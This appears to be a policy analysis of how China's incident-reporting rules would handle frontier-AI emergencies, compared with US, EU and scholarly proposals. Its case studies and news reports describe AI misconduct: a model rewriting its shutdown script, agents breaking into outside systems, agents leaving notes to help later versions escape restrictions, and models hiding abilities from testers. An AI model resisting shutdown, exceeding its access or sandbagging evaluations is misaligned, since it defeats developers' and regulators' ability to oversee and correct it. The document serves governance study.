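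The 2017 cybersecurity plan fits this case well. At the relatively major grade, local authorities would handle the response, but the CAC's national emergency office would probably step in because two provinces are involved. The CAC is therefore the likely lead (moderate confidence). If the agents had attacked an internet platform like Hugging Face instead of a training company, MIIT would have had a stronger claim to lead.

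It is much harder to decide when a case like this should become a national emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. China's published plans don't set clear thresholds either. If the agents were still active on Monday evening, officials would have to choose a response level without knowing how many systems the agents had entered.

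The rules would be even weaker if the victim were American. An incident must have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy, which most naturally means China's, so the developer might have to rely on the breach of its own test system to justify a report. Investigators abroad could also mistake the attack for a deliberate one. *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* (Cao, 2026) quotes the Chinese security scholar Shao Pengming, who warns that when an AI acts without instructions, other countries may struggle to tell an accident from sabotage.

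The new channel between Beijing and Washington could reduce this danger. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments promise a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. But Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details, and the quoted wording places no duty on companies. Without such a duty, a foreign government may learn of a break-in very late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics, and OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public address.

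### Case 3: someone uses a downloaded model to help make a pathogen

Last year the developer released the weights of one of its models for anyone to download. Someone in Changsha removes the safeguards, runs the model offline on a home computer and uses its advice to grow a dangerous pathogen. At 09:00 on Monday, doctors at a local hospital recognise a cluster of severe, unexplained illness. At 20:00, police find the computer and evidence that the pathogen was released deliberately, and at 22:00 they contact the developer.

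The outbreak is very probably not a cybersecurity incident, however many people die, because it harms no network or data. The Interim Measures require the developer to report misuse, but that duty would not clearly apply either, since the person was not using the developer's service.

If the same person had asked the developer's public chatbot the same questions, that duty would have covered any misuse the developer discovered. The developer's duties therefore depend on whose computer runs the model, even though a downloaded copy is just as dangerous to the public, and arguably more so because nobody is watching the conversation.

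The hospital, by contrast, has a clear duty to report. The timetable below uses the time limits in the State Council's 2003 regulations on public health emergencies, assuming they still apply. Under those regulations, hospitals had two hours to report an unexplained cluster to the local health authority, which had another two hours to pass the report on.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Doctors recognise the cluster |
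| By 11:00 | The hospital reports to the local health authority |
| By 13:00 | The health authority informs the local government and higher health authorities |
| 20:00 | Police find the computer and open a criminal investigation |
| 22:00 | The developer learns that someone used its model, but no clear reporting deadline starts |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Health officials and police are running the response, and no cybersecurity report is due |

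A cautious developer might still report to the CAC by 22:00 on Tuesday, under the rule that gives companies 24 hours to report a product flaw that endangers national security. It could reasonably object that a user deliberately removing the safeguards does not make the product flawed. That objection would be weaker if the developer had known before release that anyone could remove them in an afternoon.

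Health authorities would grade the outbreak by its severity and spread, so the model's involvement would not raise the grade. This could lead officials to underestimate the danger, since other people may have downloaded the model and be doing the same thing. Officials would have grounds to escalate early under the overall plan's rule on events that could grow, but only if they understood what the model could do.

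The National Health Commission would probably lead at first, under public health emergency plans, until evidence of a deliberate release prompted the leadership to set up a higher-level command. The response could also go through a national coordination mechanism for biosecurity under China's Biosecurity Law. That law was written with laboratories and biological research in mind, so the mechanism would be better suited to dealing with the outbreak than with the AI model.

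Nobody has a clear duty to deal with the remaining copies. The CAC could press Chinese websites to stop offering the model for download, but this would not affect copies on home computers or foreign sites. The developer could at least help investigators work out whether the model had provided crucial advice or only repeated textbook material. Its engineers would be needed on Monday night, but no published emergency plan requires the police or health officials to call them.

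### Case 4: a test before release finds a danger, and nobody is harmed

At 09:00 on Monday, the developer receives two test results for an unreleased model. The model can guide a novice through much of the work of making a biological weapon. In another test, it rewrote a shutdown script so it could finish its task. Engineers cut the model's power at 09:10 using separate equipment. The model has touched no outside system, and nobody outside the company has used it.

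The biological result is not a cybersecurity incident, because it has harmed no network or data. The shutdown result might be one, because the model altered a file on the developer's own computers, which could count as harm to a system. But the engineers stopped it within minutes, and it is hard to identify any negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Even if the event met the definition, it would most likely rank as ordinary, so the developer would not have to report it.

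| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The developer receives the results |
| 09:10 | Engineers cut the model's power |
| 13:00 | No report is due |
| Rest of Monday | The developer follows its own emergency plan and decides whether to tell anyone |
| Tuesday 09:00 | No report is due, unless the same danger exists in a product already on the market |

The exception on Tuesday could be important because the 24-hour rule on product flaws arguably applies if the public chatbot shares the unreleased model's biological knowledge and has weak safeguards. The developer would need to test the chatbot for this on Monday, but the rule's time limit would not start until the developer discovered the flaw.

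The Emergency Response Law is the best remaining basis for a duty to report. But the developer has a good counterargument, because it has switched the model off and a test result is not clearly a sudden event. The Interim Measures do not create a duty to report here, because the public has no access to the model.

No government emergency plan would start automatically. But if the developer voluntarily called the CAC, the overall plan could require the officials who heard to report the news upwards at once if they thought it could become a serious emergency. The CAC would be the most natural agency to take charge, though confidence in this assessment is low. The prospect of being reported upwards might make a developer hesitate to call, since a test result it could have kept private might delay the model's release.

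The developer could also decide not to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a model it had planned to launch in October, after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and continued tasks without permission, according to press reports cited by Hu and Qin. In China, registration before launch would give the CAC a chance to ask about such problems, but a model that was never released would not go through registration, even if the developer kept using it internally.

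Keeping quiet could deprive a regulator of a useful warning. Reuters' sources said that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had left notes apparently meant to help future versions escape the company's restrictions, and that monitoring had been switched off during earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether these events were connected to the break-in. Even so, a regulator that had heard about them might have asked how well the next test was isolated.

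The developer may also never find the danger. TC260 warns that some models hide their real abilities from testers, and Hu Naying acknowledges that China's methods for testing models during development still need improvement. If a test finds no danger, the model may be safe, the test may be poor, or the model may have recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

### The four cases compared

The table gives the most likely answer in each case under the assumptions above.

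| | Case 1: stolen weights | Case 2: agents break in | Case 3: pathogen | Case 4: test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable cybersecurity incident? | Probably | Probably | Very probably not | Probably not |
| Grade | Relatively major, or major if the model is very dangerous | Relatively major, under the catch-all | No cybersecurity grade; health authorities grade the outbreak | None, or ordinary |
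| Who must report | Developer | Developer, and the victim if it sees a serious threat | Hospital | Nobody clearly |
| First fixed deadline | 4 hours | 4 hours after each company learns of it | 2 hours for the hospital, if the 2003 limit still applies | None |
| Emergency plan | 2017 cybersecurity plan or MIIT's data security plan | 2017 cybersecurity plan | Public health plans, then possibly the overall plan | Developer's own plan |
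| Likely lead | CAC (low confidence) | CAC (moderate confidence) | National Health Commission (moderate confidence), until a higher command takes over | CAC (low confidence) |
| Main gap | Nobody has to know in advance how dangerous the model is | The time limit starts only when someone finds the traces | Nobody has a clear duty to deal with the other copies | The developer can keep the results private |

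## Proposals for a reporting duty made for frontier AI

China does not clearly require developers to tell the authorities when an unreleased model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for closing this gap, which would require developers to test for such dangers and decide in advance how to respond. Chinese legal scholars have gone further and drafted entire AI laws. None of these proposals is in force, and China's legal experts disagree on whether the country needs a separate AI law.

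### Whether cybersecurity reporting is enough

The main complaint about relying on the Reporting Measures is that they apply only after harm, so they leave out most near misses and dangerous test results. They also mainly bind whoever runs the affected network, even though a hospital running a downloaded model, for example, knows far less about the model's dangers than the company that trained it.

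*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains why waiting for harm before requiring a report works especially badly for some AI risks. A developer might see its chatbot helping someone make a nerve agent but would not see what the user did afterwards. If the duty to report depended on proof of injury, the developer might never learn that the duty applied, despite having the best information. The paper proposes requiring a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

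The usual reply is that China can extend its existing rules quickly. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write narrow rules for each new technology and rely on the general laws on cybersecurity and data for the rest. Zhang Linghan, who led one of the groups drafting an AI law, has defended a similar approach in two newspaper essays summarised by *AI Safety in China*. The essays argue that AI requires updates across the whole legal system, including the Road Traffic Safety Law, and not only a single new statute.

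The response to OpenClaw, which needed no new law, is the best evidence for this view. Besides the official warnings, TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the agent. *AI Safety in China* reports that the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body, collected good practice from cloud providers and ran security tests.

But OpenClaw was a public product with public code, so officials and outside engineers could examine it, which they cannot do with a model they do not know exists. A reporting duty helps a government get the warnings that strong coordination then helps it act on. Independent testers can also supply some warnings. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk-monitoring platform. But outsiders can rarely test a model before its release, so the case for stretching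 existing rules is much weaker for dangers inside a developer's laboratory.

### Tests, thresholds and plans made in advance

Zhang and colleagues want developers to adopt "frontier safety policies". In such a policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of each would be too risky without extra protection, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. For example, a company might promise to secure a model's weights much more tightly once the model could give someone real help building a biological weapon. A company that makes these decisions early does not have to improvise in a crisis. It should also find it easier to be strict, because it does not yet have a profitable new model waiting for release.

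The researchers compare this to writing fire-resistant building codes instead of adding fire escapes. Their proposal therefore concentrates on the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law:

| Phase | What developers and the authorities would do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Write safety policies, agree on standard tests, share information about threats, and set up direct channels between developers and government |
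| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests from users, and look for signs that a model is copying itself onto rented computers |

The proposed response to an incident is to restrict access to the dangerous model, including inside the company, and cut off the computing power it needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and companies would run drills based on past incidents and near misses.

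The direct channel is the part of the proposal closest to a new reporting duty. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which Chinese agency would receive the reports or how quickly a developer would have to send them, but they give examples of what might trigger a report. In its 2025 policy, Google DeepMind promises to share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level of capability, and Anthropic has made a similar promise to the US government. A Chinese rule modelled on these promises would base reporting on what a model can do, so officials could learn of a danger before it hurt anyone.

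Zhang and colleagues first suggest extending the checks that public AI services already face. Under GB/T 45654-2025, a provider must keep documents on its training data, data labelling and monitoring plans, and its model must pass an assessment covering 31 risks. The researchers would add a safety policy to the required documents and add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the current model's abilities. Regulators might also require developers to run a set of tests designed by Shanghai AI Lab and report the results.

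TC260 has touched on this subject before. Its February 2024 technical document, which the standard's drafters drew on, told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons.

Adding to the existing checks would be quick, but it would only partly cover the case of the Hangzhou developer with two alarming test results. The developer would have to show regulators the biological result if it wanted to launch the model, but not if only its own engineers used the model. Zhang and colleagues also suggest writing the duty into a future AI law. That would take longer, but a law could cover unreleased models and would give ministries the legal basis they need to impose new duties.

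### Promises that companies have not kept

Voluntary safety policies have a poor record, which is the strongest argument for making them compulsory. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. The Chinese signatories were MiniMax, Zhipu AI and 01.AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three has published a framework, and eight of the twenty have failed to keep the promise.

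Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but has not released the results. Developers can also weaken policies they have already published. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem alone.

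This record is good evidence that China should not rely on promises. It is weaker evidence that compulsory policies would work, because a company could meet the requirement with a poor policy. It could set its thresholds so high that no model ever reached them, or run tests too easy to reveal a danger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. They also warn that companies checking themselves may report too little, while government requirements may become too rigid.

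The CAC could reduce the problem by setting a few thresholds itself. For example, it could require a report whenever a test showed that a model could substantially help a novice make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties. Companies would still run the tests, so the CAC would also need the right to repeat some of them. Otherwise, the most careful developers would file the most reports and might attract the most scrutiny.

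### What California, New York and the European Union require

Some foreign governments have written incident rules specifically for advanced AI. The most useful comparisons for China are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
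|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Reporting Measures | A cybersecurity incident in one of the top three grades | 1–4 hours | Provincial CAC, for most operators | In force since November 2025 |
| SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | In force since January 2026 |
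| RAISE Act | A safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | New York State authorities | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code | A "serious incident", which usually requires harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and other limits for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |

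The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models who do not sign it must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act together on 2 August 2026, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

China has by far the shortest deadlines and, for some incidents, the lowest thresholds. A direct loss of 5 million yuan is enough to require a report to the CAC. One of California's triggers requires a catastrophe, which Gomez and colleagues describe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion of damage to property.

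The foreign rules do not fully solve the problem of late reporting either. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The theft from the Hangzhou developer would probably have to be reported within four hours in Zhejiang, but might never have to be reported in California. The Chinese rules are stronger here because they treat copying the weights as harm to data.

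California's SB 53 has one reporting trigger that China could usefully borrow. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. The rule exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, so a developer would not have to report a model that rewrote its shutdown script in such a test. However, SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. No published Chinese rule provides for the CAC to receive similar information about unreleased models.

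Both American laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which is the core of what Zhang and colleagues propose for China. The maximum fines are modest, at $1 million under SB 53 and $3 million for repeated violations of the RAISE Act. China's Cybersecurity Law already allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), so a Chinese version would not need penalties much heavier than that to match the American ones.

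Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Chinese rules offer only uncertain leniency. Adding the EU principle to them would probably lead to more early reports than shortening the deadline, which is already only four hours.

### The AI law that China has not yet written

China's central government announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The national legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 the law did not appear to be an urgent priority, according to *AI Safety in China*. The legislature included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500.

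On 31 July 2026, Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, said that China would speed up work on the law, according to the same industry digest. This is the clearest recent sign of progress, but the commission cannot pass laws itself, and the digest gives no date for a draft.

Scholars have written their own versions in the meantime. One from March 2024, by the group that Zhang Linghan led, appears in translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). All developers and providers would have to report major AI safety and security incidents "promptly". Stricter rules would apply to "critical AI", a category that includes AI used in critical infrastructure and foundation models above a certain size or scale of use. The companies responsible for critical AI would have to:

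- write an emergency plan and activate it as soon as an incident happened;
- report AI security incidents promptly, without the limitation to major ones;
- assess the system's risks at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the authorities.

They could also interrupt the system's operation in an emergency, and the authorities would hold regular drills for them.

For frontier AI, this would be a considerable improvement on the Reporting Measures. The duty would apply to the AI system instead of the network, and it would cover development as well as public services, so a company could not avoid it by not releasing a model. The yearly assessment might also alert officials to a dangerous ability before anyone had used it, though the information could be many months old by then. "Promptly" is vaguer than a four-hour limit, but the draft leaves room for more detailed reporting rules.

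The same draft would require the authorities to prepare an emergency plan for AI and grade incidents by their harm and reach. Companies would report to the "main oversight department for AI", but the draft uses this term for all the central and local departments that supervise AI within their own fields. A new national mechanism would coordinate these departments, with no single lead regulator. Unless later rules named one recipient for reports, a developer whose model escaped would have to work out which department to contact.

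The other well-known proposal, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities, according to Legal 500. Developers would then have an obvious agency to report to. In an outbreak or a bombing, the regulator would have to work under whoever was commanding doctors and police, but those commanders would know which agency to ask about the model.

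Zhou Hui, who led one of the groups writing model laws, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous AI. Zhou argues that the existing rules are poorly coordinated and leave authority unclear, and that the new power should have strict conditions to prevent abuse. The power would be most useful when a test revealed a serious danger that did not yet meet the legal definition of an emergency, because officials could stop work on the model without having to argue that a test result was a sudden event.

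Experts were still releasing new drafts in autumn 2026, and Concordia AI covered them in its 15 October newsletter. None of the scholars' drafts binds the legislature. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the government had become much more cautious about AI rules and that many academic debates seemed to have little influence on policy. The planning agency's promise suggests that this caution may be easing, but not that lawmakers will adopt any particular reporting duty.

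A binding standard for AI agents might arrive before the law. In July 2026 China's standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard for the security of agents that serve the public. The CAC is in charge of the standard, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. The announcement does not include a duty to report incidents, but the standard could lead to earlier reports if it required agents to keep accurate logs.

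### Notice across borders

Stolen weights or an escaped model could reach another country within minutes, so a national reporting duty would solve only part of the problem. In November 2025 about 40 experts from China and abroad contributed to a proposal for a global system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work for the World Internet Conference. Under the proposal, countries would share testing tools and early warnings, and emergency protocols would let them suspend risky experiments or stop a model's deployment once they identified a catastrophic risk.

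The CAC organises the conference, which gives the proposal a route to China's main AI regulator. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so *AI Safety in China* concludes that experts rather than senior politicians are driving the discussion so far.

#### When to warn other countries

Gomez and colleagues have published eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm: a model assisting with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which governments must always report certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS, however few people are ill.

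For other incidents, officials would consider how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether it was reversible. They would also group related incidents that seemed minor on their own. A near miss could lead to an "alert", a less urgent form of notice, if it revealed a weakness that other systems might share.

Under these criteria, China would immediately notify other countries about the stolen weights and the escaped agents in the Hangzhou examples. It would do the same for the pathogen once investigators established that the model had helped make it. The alarming test results would probably lead to an alert at most, because Gomez and colleagues designed the immediate triggers for dangers that appear in actual use.

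The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and found that five warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria are useful, but they may miss weapons risks that the system is meant to catch early, and the result depends heavily on the information available about the AI's role.

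#### The talks between China and the United States

China and the United States held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the second round never took place. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the dialogue, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This was a convenient starting point because neither government had to limit its own use of AI.

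By September the United States was proposing a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Officials discussed AI during that month's trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel.

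Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report that American military analysts used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when a senior analyst noticed the mistake.

It is unclear whether either country would have to report an ordinary chatbot's mistake through the new channel, even if it nearly caused a military clash. The Chinese announcement refers to "AI incidents", while the American version in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* refers to "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence. The two terms mean the same thing if "SI" is only Trump's preferred name for AI, but if it covers only the most advanced models, such a mistake might not count.

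In October, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which set out what the next round of US-China AI talks could settle. The two sides would need to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail to report them, and what should happen if one side failed to report. China has not yet answered largely the same questions for its own developers.

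Little of this had been settled publicly by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either government should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

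Both sides also face an organisational problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and follow through, support from national leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". China would have to settle which agency is in charge. The CAC is likely to receive a developer's report first, but the trade negotiators who discussed the channel are in a different part of government. If a Chinese model escaped, somebody would have to decide, probably within hours, whether to tell a foreign rival.

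The United States and China do not appear to have a working channel for AI incidents yet. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing it as something the two countries planned to establish, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two weeks later, a Caixin article by Gilad Abiri listed the next round of talks as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced since then that the talks took place.

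Until the channel opens, Chinese officials who wanted to warn Washington would have to use ordinary diplomatic contacts or CNCERT's links with computer emergency teams abroad. Those teams already exchange technical warnings, so it would make sense to contact them first if an agent were breaking into American servers, but they would be much less help with a model that could design a pathogen.
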